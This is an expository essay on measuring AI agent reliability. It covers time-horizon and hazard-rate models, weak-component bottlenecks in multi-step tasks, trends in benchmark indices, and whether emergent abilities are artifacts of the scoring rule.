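On METR's benchmark, evaluators can't easily observe individual steps, so the debate over independence has turned to the hazard rate. Ord assumed in 2025 that this rate stays constant through a task, which gives an agent a half-life. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution. Written in terms of the 50% horizon T₅₀, it is:

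P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/T₅₀)ᵏ)

The exponent *k* determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when *k* = 1, where the formula reduces to Ord's, falls when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. At *k* = 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed length of the task doubles.

Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord concluded that his constant hazard rate was probably wrong, because *k* was significantly below 1 in every case. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also noticed that *k* had hardly changed over successive generations of models, further evidence that progress had lowered the hazard rate throughout the task.

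The table adds the Weibull curve to the earlier comparison for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Curve | Success on a 12-minute task | Success on a five-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 87% | 3% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 77% | 16% | 3 seconds |
| Logistic with β = 0.86 | 80% | 20% | 17 seconds |

Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. His fits of the two curves gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20, and Ord concluded that horizons at such high reliability are very uncertain.

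Even the 80% horizon can lead to a very different assessment of an agent than the 50% horizon. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. The agent's 50% horizon was almost five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. A company that needs work done correctly 80% of the time would therefore have seen much less progress than the 50% horizon suggested.

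METR reads both horizons off the same logistic curve, so their ratio depends only on the steepness of that curve. Setting success to 80% in the logistic formula gives:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = 4^(−1/β)

The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a β of about 0.58, compared with about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer agent's curve is flatter, so it fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on very long ones than you would expect from its 50% horizon alone. Ord had expected this difference to appear as a lower, more human *k*. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of *k* for Claude Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents, although he noted that the data for any one model are noisy.

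### What a horizon curve cannot reveal

A flat curve has two possible causes. The agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, for instance because the riskiest decisions come early. Or the curve may combine results from easy and hard tasks of the same length, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve cannot distinguish a falling hazard rate within tasks from differences in difficulty between them. The model assumes that each task's difficulty multiplies its hazard rate by the same factor throughout, and that all tasks share the same *k*. A logistic curve with steepness β can then arise from any *k* equal to or greater than β, given a suitable mixture of difficulties. For example, a curve with β = 0.8 could come from a falling hazard rate (*k* = 0.8), a constant one (*k* = 1) or a rising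 one (*k* = 2), and no amount of extra data of the same kind would distinguish them. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate but differed in difficulty, fitting a single Weibull curve gave a *k* of 0.53. Under Hamilton and Ord's interpretation, that value would have been clear evidence of a falling rate.

A steep curve can rule out some possibilities. A β above 1 excludes a constant or falling rate in this model. β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio is less than a tenth, so all three explanations remain open.

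Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing a two-hour task once. The longest task on which an agent has an even chance of succeeding twice in two attempts should therefore be half its ordinary 50% horizon. If the rate rises within a task, the second hour of a long task is riskier than a second attempt at the first hour, so the horizon for two successes is more than half the ordinary one; if the rate falls, it is less than half. In general, the ordinary horizon is 2^(1/*k*) times the horizon for two successes in two attempts and 4^(1/*k*) times the horizon for four successes in four attempts.

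In METR's public data, the horizon for four successes was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, according to a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's own analysis, no model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the side of a falling rate. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the intervals for the five strongest models in METR's original data lay entirely on the side of a rising rate.

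This second finding is fragile. In METR's later release, the same comparison favored a rising rate for only three of five strong models. When Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, it favored a rising rate for none of ten models. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a logistic curve describes the data. These assumptions cannot be verified with METR's data. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though the central proof rests on established results in survival statistics.

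The hardest assumption to defend is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If long tasks are a harder kind of task, with difficulty growing faster than the time humans need, the results would look the same even if the risk within any given task never rose. Zhao therefore proposes testing agents repeatedly on the opening portions of a single task, with errors deliberately inserted in some runs.

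The running-sum experiment was a simple test of this kind because it followed one task turn by turn. The hazard rate is calculated only from runs that have not yet failed, so the relevant measure is accuracy after a fully correct history. For the smaller models, this accuracy fell as the number of turns grew, so their hazard rate rose, while for the largest it stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns. The experiment left out planning, and there may be no general answer for all agents and tasks.

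The cause of the curve does not affect predictions of success on a new task of a given length, but it matters to someone supervising an agent partway through a job. If the hazard rate really falls during a task, an agent that has worked for an hour without trouble has passed the most dangerous part. If tasks merely differ in difficulty, an hour without trouble suggests that this task is one of the easier ones, and the supervisor has no reason to expect the next one to go as well.

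### Why repeated runs usually agree

Zhao's method works because an agent's repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome more often than they would by chance. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. They expected about 60% if runs were independent and the agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.

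Like GPT-5's results near its 50% horizon, the excess points to differences between tasks, so retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs on tasks of a given length might have a 50% chance on every task, in which case it would solve 98% of them at least once in six attempts. But if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, six attempts would still solve only half.

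Repeated attempts at a task don't directly show whether an agent lacks an ability or slipped by chance, even when every attempt fails. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing six times in a row. Slips alone can also produce unanimous failure when a task has many steps. An agent that gets every kind of step right 80% of the time finishes a 20-step task about 1% of the time, so six attempts will very likely all fail, even though it lacks none of the required abilities.

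Every attempt can also fail because of something outside the model, such as a faulty task, a time limit or a harness that lacks a necessary tool. A problem with the computers may also affect runs that evaluators launch together. Zhao tested for this and found no clear evidence that runs from the same batch agreed more often than runs from different batches, but the test was too weak to rule out a moderate difference.

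Logs of failed runs can separate these cases better than scores can. If six attempts fail at the same step, the agent probably lacks something that step requires, and more attempts or slightly better general accuracy won't help. If they fail at six different steps, the agent can probably do each one, and fewer errors or better repair could take it from never finishing the task to usually finishing it.

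## How one weak component holds back a task and a benchmark average

An agent that fails at the same step in every attempt probably has one component much weaker than the rest. The product formula can still describe such an agent if each component has its own success rate.

### One weak component out of four

Suppose an agent has to find the right files, run the code, read a figure and report the result. Each of these four components has to work once, and they succeed or fail independently, so:

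P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

The agent reads the figure correctly 10% of the time, and each of the other three components works 50% of the time, so the agent completes 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 of its attempts, or about 1%. The table shows what happens when developers raise the weak component's success rate to 0.90 and the other three to 0.95, in either order.

| Stage | Weak component | Other three | End-to-end success |
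|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Only the other three improved | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9% |
| Only the weak component improved | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11% |
| All four improved | 0.90 | 0.95 | 77% |

If the developers start with the other three components, nearly perfecting them raises the success rate by only 7 percentage points, and fixing the weak component then adds 69. If they fix the weak component first, the success rate rises by 10 points, and improving the other three then adds 66. In both orders, fixing the weak component multiplies the success rate by 9 and improving the other three multiplies it by about 7, but whichever improvement happens last adds the most percentage points. A sudden rise after a fix to figure reading therefore doesn't mean that figure reading accounts for most of the progress.

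Perfecting a component multiplies end-to-end success by 1 divided by the component's current success rate. If the component succeeds 10% of the time, the agent finishes ten times as many tasks. At 50% it finishes twice as many, and at 95% only about 5% more. The weak component also limits end-to-end success, since an agent that reads only 10% of figures correctly can't finish more than 10% of its attempts.

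Progress below that ceiling is hard to detect. On a test of ten such tasks, attempted once each, the original agent has an 88% chance of scoring zero, and it still has a 41% chance after the other three components reach 0.95. An evaluator could report that nothing had changed, although the agent had become almost seven times as likely to finish each task.

The bottleneck can be a component that does well on single questions but is used in many steps. A component with accuracy *p* that is used in *m* steps contributes a factor of *p*ᵐ to the task's success rate. At 98% accuracy over 50 steps, that factor is only 0.36, while a component with 70% accuracy used in a single step contributes 0.70. Perfecting the 98% component would multiply success by 2.7, compared with 1.4 for the 70% component. An evaluator who tested each component only on isolated questions would wrongly choose the 70% component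 as the one to improve first.

### When the agent has another way

Sometimes the agent can do without the weak component. If it can't read a figure, for instance, it may find the same numbers in a data file. That part of the task then succeeds if either route works. Suppose the weak component succeeds with probability *p* and the alternative with probability *a*. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

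1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

In the next table, the other three components stay at 0.95 and the weak one rises from 0.10 to 0.90, as before, but the agent now has an alternative.

| Success rate of the alternative | Success before the fix | Success after the fix | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 9% | 77% | 69 points |
| 0.25 | 28% | 79% | 51 points |
| 0.50 | 47% | 81% | 34 points |
| 0.80 | 70% | 84% | 14 points |

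The better the alternative to a weak component, the less that component holds back the task, and the less end-to-end success improves when developers fix it. If the alternative works half the time, the improvement is half as large as it would be with no alternative.

These estimates are optimistic because they assume the agent notices when a route has failed. An agent that misreads a figure and accepts the wrong number will never look for the data file. Both routes can also fail for the same reason, such as when the data was never published.

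Economists make a similar distinction between inputs that complement each other and inputs that can replace each other. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* includes both in a model of why some countries are so much richer than others. When inputs are complements, a problem at any point in a production chain can reduce output substantially. When substitution is easy, as it is among consumer goods, total output depends disproportionately on the most productive producers. Similarly, an agent with several routes to an answer depends mostly on its best one, while an agent with a single route depends on that route's weakest component.

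### The O-ring theory

The economist Michael Kremer used the product formula to explain differences in wages and national income. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Leaving out capital, his formula for a firm with *n* tasks is:

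Expected output = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

*B* is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each *q* is the average share of the product's value that remains after a worker does one task. A *q* of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time or one who always takes 5% off its value. The formula therefore covers tasks where any mistake ruins the product as well as tasks where mistakes only lower its quality.

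Kremer assumed that a firm can't replace quality with quantity. In his example, two mediocre chefs can't make up for the lack of a good one. The same is often true of AI agents. If one agent can't read a figure, adding another that can't read it either doesn't help. The million-step Towers of Hanoi system was an exception because it could pick out the correct answer by voting among many inexpensive ones.

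His analysis of bottlenecks starts with an economy in which every worker in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, becomes half as good. Output falls by 75%, however many other tasks there are. The value of being better at any other task also falls by 75%, so people have less reason to train for those tasks, and skills across the economy decline further.

The other components also limit how much fixing the weak one helps. In the four-component task, raising the weak component by one percentage point adds about 0.1 points to end-to-end success when the other three are at 0.50, but almost 0.9 points when they are at 0.95. Developers gain the most from fixing a bottleneck when the other components already work well, so a company may reasonably leave it alone until then.

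Firms in Kremer's model avoid lopsided teams. A firm with excellent workers in all tasks but one will outbid other firms for an excellent worker in the last, so people of similar skill end up working together. AI developers have less freedom to match components by quality. They can add tools or call on a second model, but many of a model's strengths and weaknesses come from the same training, so they can't replace its memory alone with a better one. Lopsided combinations that competition would remove from Kremer's economy may therefore persist for years in AI systems.

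### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes found a similar pattern in the growth of electric power networks. He called a component that lags behind the rest of an advancing system a "reverse salient". In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traced the phrase to a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where the Germans had pushed a bulge into the French line and the French concentrated their forces on correcting it. For Thomas Edison, the reverse salient was the filament of the electric lamp, which burned out too quickly. The rest of the lighting system could not develop until he dealt with that problem.

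Hughes preferred "reverse salient" to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid and too simple. A military front is uneven along its whole length, and parts of it can fall back as well as advance. He also stressed that a reverse salient has to lag behind other parts of the system, so an engineer can't recognize one by examining a component in isolation. Likewise, in the four-component task, a component with a success rate of 0.90 is the strongest if the others are at 0.50 and the weakest if they are at 0.99.

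A component can become a problem again after engineers have solved it. The technology writer Nicholas Carr gave the example of refrigeration on his blog, Rough Type. The standard method of cooling was good enough for many years, until computer processors produced so much heat that cooling limited the design of chips and data centers. Similarly, a component of an AI agent may work well on short tasks but hold back longer ones. A component with 98% accuracy contributes 0.90 to the product when a task uses it five times, and few developers would worry about it. When a task uses it 50 times, the same component contributes only 0.36.

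### Mollick's slides

Ethan Mollick applied Hughes's idea to AI in his December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, using slide presentations as his main example. He wrote that language models had been able for over a year to read a long source, choose the important ideas and summarize each one for a slide. But they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were limited and rather dull. Google's NotebookLM then combined a capable language model with a new image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and produced every slide as a single picture. Mollick gave his own book to both kinds of system and found that the picture-based slides could take on almost any style, with coherent text and few errors. He concluded that poor image generation had been holding back presentations, documents and visual communication in general.

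The example fits the model in that the new slides depended on strong reading and summarizing, without which a better image generator would have been of little use. It is weaker evidence of a jump in success. Mollick compared a few presentations by eye and did not measure how often either system succeeded. The code-based systems had also improved a lot and already made usable slides, so success was well above zero before the change. Finally, the image generator gave the system a second way to make slides rather than fixing the weak component, which was building them from code, and users could not edit the pictures it produced.

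Mollick also uses "bottleneck" for problems that have little effect on the average success rate. He describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies, in two days. The researchers equated this to about 12 years of human work. The model could not open supplementary files or email study authors to ask for unpublished data. These limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick counts them as a bottleneck because a person still has to handle the cases where they matter. In the product formula, a component that fails so rarely barely lowers the success rate. It prevents full automation only if the user needs every review to be complete or can't tell in advance which ones need a person.

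### From one task to a hundred

A benchmark average can rise smoothly even when the success rate on every task jumps. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks like the one above, each with three components at 0.95 and one at 0.10. The agent has a 9% chance of solving each task before developers fix its weak component and a 77% chance afterward, so the benchmark average also rises from 9% to 77% as they fix all the tasks. How gradually it rises depends on how many tasks share the same weak component.

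If all 100 tasks have the same weak component, fixing it raises the average by 69 points. If ten components each hold back a different ten tasks, each fix raises the average by about 7 points. Developers who fix one component per release would see ten equal rises, which look like steady progress.

Tasks may also differ in how good the weak component has to be. One figure might be a simple bar chart and another a crowded map, so an agent that gradually improves at reading figures will solve the bar chart several releases earlier. When a few tasks are easy, most are of middling difficulty and a few are very hard, the average follows an S-curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this shape to describe real benchmarks:

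Score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic function from the time-horizon formula, *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is smaller when the tasks vary more in difficulty, so the score rises more slowly as capability increases. To go from 10% to 90%, a model needs an increase in capability of about 4.4/α.

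The table compares the three cases over ten releases. The common bottleneck disappears with release 5. For the tasks of varied difficulty, developers have unlocked a share σ(*r* − 5) by release *r*.

| Release | One shared bottleneck | Ten bottlenecks, one fixed per release | Widely varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 22% | 12% |
| 4 | 9% | 36% | 27% |
| 5 | 77% | 43% | 43% |
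| 6 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| 8 | 77% | 63% | 74% |
| 10 | 77% | 77% | 77% |

All three benchmarks start and finish at the same scores, and on each one the probability of solving any single task rises from 9% to 77% in one release. Someone who sees only the averages would call the progress sudden on one benchmark and gradual on the other two. Results for individual tasks would correct that impression by showing which tasks improved together.

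The average jumps only if the other components are already strong. The fix in the example adds 69 points when the other three are at 0.95, 41 points when they are at 0.80, and only 10 when they are at 0.50. The other components must be even stronger when a task has more of them. With nine other components instead of three, the same fix adds 50 points if they are all at 0.95 but only 11 if they are all at 0.80.

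For the average to jump suddenly, the bottleneck must also affect many of the tasks, and developers must fix it between one measurement and the next. If they raise the weak component from 0.10 to 0.90 over eight releases, the average climbs by about 9 points with each release. But an evaluator who tests only before the first release and after the last will record a single rise of 69 points. Infrequent testing and the choice of scoring rule can both make gradual progress look sudden.

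### A steady index with a break in it

Ho and colleagues used their formula to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, based on 1,324 scores. The research organization Epoch AI, where several of them work, publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single scale is useful because a benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both score zero or both score 100%. The method links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

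On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The increase was nearly linear, although the calculation didn't use the models' release dates. At that rate, the best score would rise from 10% to 90% in about two years on a benchmark with α = 4 and in about eight years on one with α = 1.

The straight line is what one would expect from many benchmarks with different bottlenecks, even if individual benchmarks jump suddenly. If one benchmark out of 38 jumped by 69 points, a simple average would rise by less than 2. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. This works fairly well, since on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But the errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified,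 a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the index into four abilities and also finds uneven progress. Models had passed every human comparison group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and in the summer of 2026 they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic work. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but still trailed human experts. A single index averages these abilities, so strength in some can hide weakness in another.

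Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the rescaled index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, but notes that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested this more carefully, using four measures of progress: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each measure, checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process.

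On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In a later update, Epoch AI reported that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The best score also rose by 6 points between OpenAI's o1-mini that September and its o1 three months later, as much as non-reasoning models gained in a year. Part of that rise may reflect o1-mini's smaller size.

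A shared bottleneck would produce this kind of one-off rise. Mathematics and programming tasks often need a long chain of correct reasoning, so better reasoning would help with many of them at once, and OpenAI introduced that improvement within a few months. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If so, the test has a bottleneck that better reasoning does not remove. But WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

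Removing a bottleneck can also explain some of the faster trend. The index is a log-odds scale, ln(P/(1 − P)), which turns the S-curve into a straight line. In the four-component task, raising the other three components from 0.50 to 0.95 adds 2.0 units of log-odds while the weak component is at 0.10. The same improvement adds 3.3 units once the weak component is at 0.90, because it no longer limits the task's success rate to 0.10. Progress in the other components therefore raises the index about 1.6 times as much after the fix. The task is invented, so the comparison with a two- to threefold speedup is only rough, but it suggests that removing a bottleneck would not account for the whole change. The new training methods probably also made other components improve faster.

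Nobody can yet separate these causes. Epoch AI points out that written reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of computing power while answering all arrived within a few months of each other. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well. The estimated change in the index dates from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, so either the estimate is imprecise or something else started the speedup.

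### Does another bottleneck take its place?

Even so, useful abilities may still not arrive suddenly, because removing one bottleneck exposes the next. Carr's *Reverse salients*, on Rough Type, makes this point about technology in general: progress resumes after each solution only until the next reverse salient forms. Mollick expects the same of AI, and writes that every leap so far has left further areas where people are still necessary.

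The arithmetic supports the skeptic on timing. Suppose all four components start with a success rate of 0.10 and developers raise them to 0.90 one after another. End-to-end success goes from 0.01% to 0.09%, then to 0.8%, 7% and finally 66%. Each fix multiplies success by nine, but a user would hardly notice the first two, so anyone who expected a breakthrough from either would have been wrong. But a series of bottlenecks only delays the jump. The last fix still raises success by 58 points, and the small early gains are a poor guide to its effect.

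Developers also use bottlenecks to decide where to focus their work. In American Heritage, Hughes describes inventors who look for the lagging parts of an advancing technology and concentrate on those. Mollick believes AI companies do the same, and he cites AI's mathematical ability, which improved rapidly once it had become an obvious obstacle. A weakness that has lasted for years may therefore disappear soon after it becomes the main thing holding a product back. Developers have the most reason to fix weaknesses that many tasks share, and fixing those makes a benchmark average jump.

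How much AI companies can improve a weak component by targeting it depends on whether they can measure success. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted. A computer can check most answers in both fields automatically, so they suit reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check. Memory may be an example. Mollick reported in December 2025 that memory had improved very little, although many companies were working on it, while reading, mathematics and general knowledge had advanced quickly.

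Research on AI itself may run into bottlenecks that better models don't remove. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that this depends on how easily one input to research can replace another. Human labor could become the limit if agents can do only some parts of the work, perhaps because they lack a good researcher's taste. Data or computing power for experiments could also become the limit. By their rough calculation, each additional point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and think it has been rising.

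Other bottlenecks are outside an AI company's control. Kremer noted that a bottleneck makes the missing skill very valuable, but markets may fail to supply it when it depends on public services such as electricity or the police. Mollick gives the example of drug development, where an AI system might identify ten times as many promising drugs, but researchers would still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and follow them over time, and the US Food and Drug Administration would still have to review the results. The speed of trials and approvals would then limit how many new drugs reach patients, however good the system became at finding candidates.

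## Sudden abilities and the choice of scoring rule

A sudden rise in a test score may come from a change in the AI system or from the way evaluators score it. Researchers first debated this for language models that answered short questions, before agents could do much multi-step work. The arguments carry over to agents because an answer made of several pieces of text resembles a task made of several steps.

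### Emergent abilities

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as developers give the model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training text and more computing power. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which test performance did not improve so smoothly. Models over a wide range of sizes did no better than guessing, and then larger models scored far above chance. Wei's team called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

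Arithmetic was a prominent example of a sudden ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

Another example shows why the claim worried people trying to predict what larger models would do. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the architecture and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change by using about eight times as much training compute.

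Wei and colleagues had already written that exact-match scoring, which credits an answer only if all of it is right, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label.

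### Five tokens, all correct

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring rules were the main cause of the jumps. If a correct answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, exact match follows the product formula with *n* = 5.

| Token accuracy | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
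|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, token accuracy rises by a constant amount and the number of wrong tokens falls by a constant amount, while the exact-match score rises by 5 points at first and by 26 at the end.

The team tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, the models' scores on the longer answers jumped. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also gave the models many more questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test. On the larger test, even the smallest models scored above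 chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although the researchers acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct option from 49% to 51% raises the score from zero to full credit. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps too.

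Schaeffer's team looked for this in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Exact match and the multiple-choice rule accounted for over 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified by hand. That share is hard to interpret by itself, since the most widely used scoring rules would account for most of the jumps even if the rule made no difference. Rescoring is better evidence, and the jumps disappeared when the team scored Google's LaMDA models by the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. The team also used a discontinuous score to create jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any.

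The paper won an outstanding-paper award at the NeurIPS conference, according to Schaeffer's website. He told Stanford HAI that bigger models perform better, but that there was no evidence they were more than the sum of their parts. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists said the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

### Combining skills

The five-token example treats every token alike, but many tasks combine different skills. Two groups of researchers worked out how this affects when new abilities appear.

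Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assume that understanding any passage of text takes a few randomly drawn skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. They imagine testing a language model with multiple-choice questions about each passage. They define the model's competence on a skill as its success rate on passages that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills as its success rate on passages that need both.

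Arora and Goyal derive these success rates from the loss. Some of the loss is unavoidable because human writers are unpredictable. They assume that the rest, the excess loss, closely tracks the model's mistakes on the questions. Under a published scaling law, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. If the passages are joined in pairs, each pair contains on average twice as many mistakes as a single passage, so the larger model makes about as many mistakes per pair as the smaller one makes per passage. The minimum competence that the theory guarantees for the smaller model on single skills therefore holds for the larger model on pairs of skills.

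Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and a third extends it to sets of eight. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute.

This account explains how a model could manage combinations it has never seen. With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on 18 trillion tokens. A model that is competent on even a tenth of those sets must have learned to combine skills in ways that were not in its training data. The theory predicts gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". They point out that gradual improvement can look like a quick transition when researchers plot model size on a logarithmic axis. The theory depends on its assumptions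 about random combinations and excess loss, and covers only text like the training data.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tracked a combined ability as it developed during training. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images left out some combinations. The hardest of these was the small blue triangle, which differed from every training image in at least two attributes.

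The researchers used three classifiers to estimate the probabilities that each drawing had the right shape, color and size, then multiplied the three probabilities to get a score. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data but kept using red, the more common color. It produced small blue triangles only around the fortieth pass, when the score rose suddenly. An average of the three probabilities would have risen much more smoothly. Color had been keeping the score low, so part of the jump came from a real change in how the model used color, and multiplication made that change more visible.

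Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula. If a task needs *n* abilities, and the model learns each one with probability *p* in any time step and never forgets it, the chance that it has learned all of them after *t* steps is:

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

The table uses *p* = 0.05.

| Abilities needed | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to a 50% chance | Steps to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 45 |
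| 10 | 31 | 53 | 89 |
| 100 | 74 | 97 | 134 |

Okawa and colleagues describe learning as much sharper when a task needs more abilities, but the rise from 10% to 90% success actually takes longer, at 60 time steps for a hundred abilities compared with 42 for one. It looks sharper because it follows a long period with almost no success. They found a partly similar pattern with photographs of faces but warn against applying their results directly to large models.

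### A Korean test of dates and zodiac signs

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) looked for accumulated error in a test whose steps could be scored individually. A computer program generated 50 questions about dates and 50 about zodiac signs, each with a worked solution. In one date question, someone says on Korea's National Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after that birthday. It has to identify the holiday as October 3, count back to October 1, count forward to October 4, and convert the result to the lunar calendar.

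The team tested 20 models, all from 2024. GPT-4o compared each response with the worked solution and marked the first wrong step. Models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations solved almost nothing. Above that level, scores rose steeply, reaching 45% for OpenAI's o1.

Son and colleagues then left out the five best models, fitted a straight line to the others' results at each step, and used it to predict how the five would do. The predictions were accurate at every step except the last. Since the last step of a zodiac question is a simple division, they doubted that the best models had gained a new ability. They suggested that errors had accumulated over the steps, and that dividing the task more finely would show steady progress.

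Their own figures give reason to doubt this reading. The share of correct responses never rises from one step to the next for any model, so each figure appears to be the share of responses still correct at that point. If so, each figure already reflects errors from earlier steps, and dividing the final figure by the one before it gives the success rate on the last step alone. The table shows this rate for nine models on the date questions.

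| Model | Correct before the last step | Correct at the end | Success rate on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 10% | 31% |
| o1 | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 28% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 34% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 32% | 80% |

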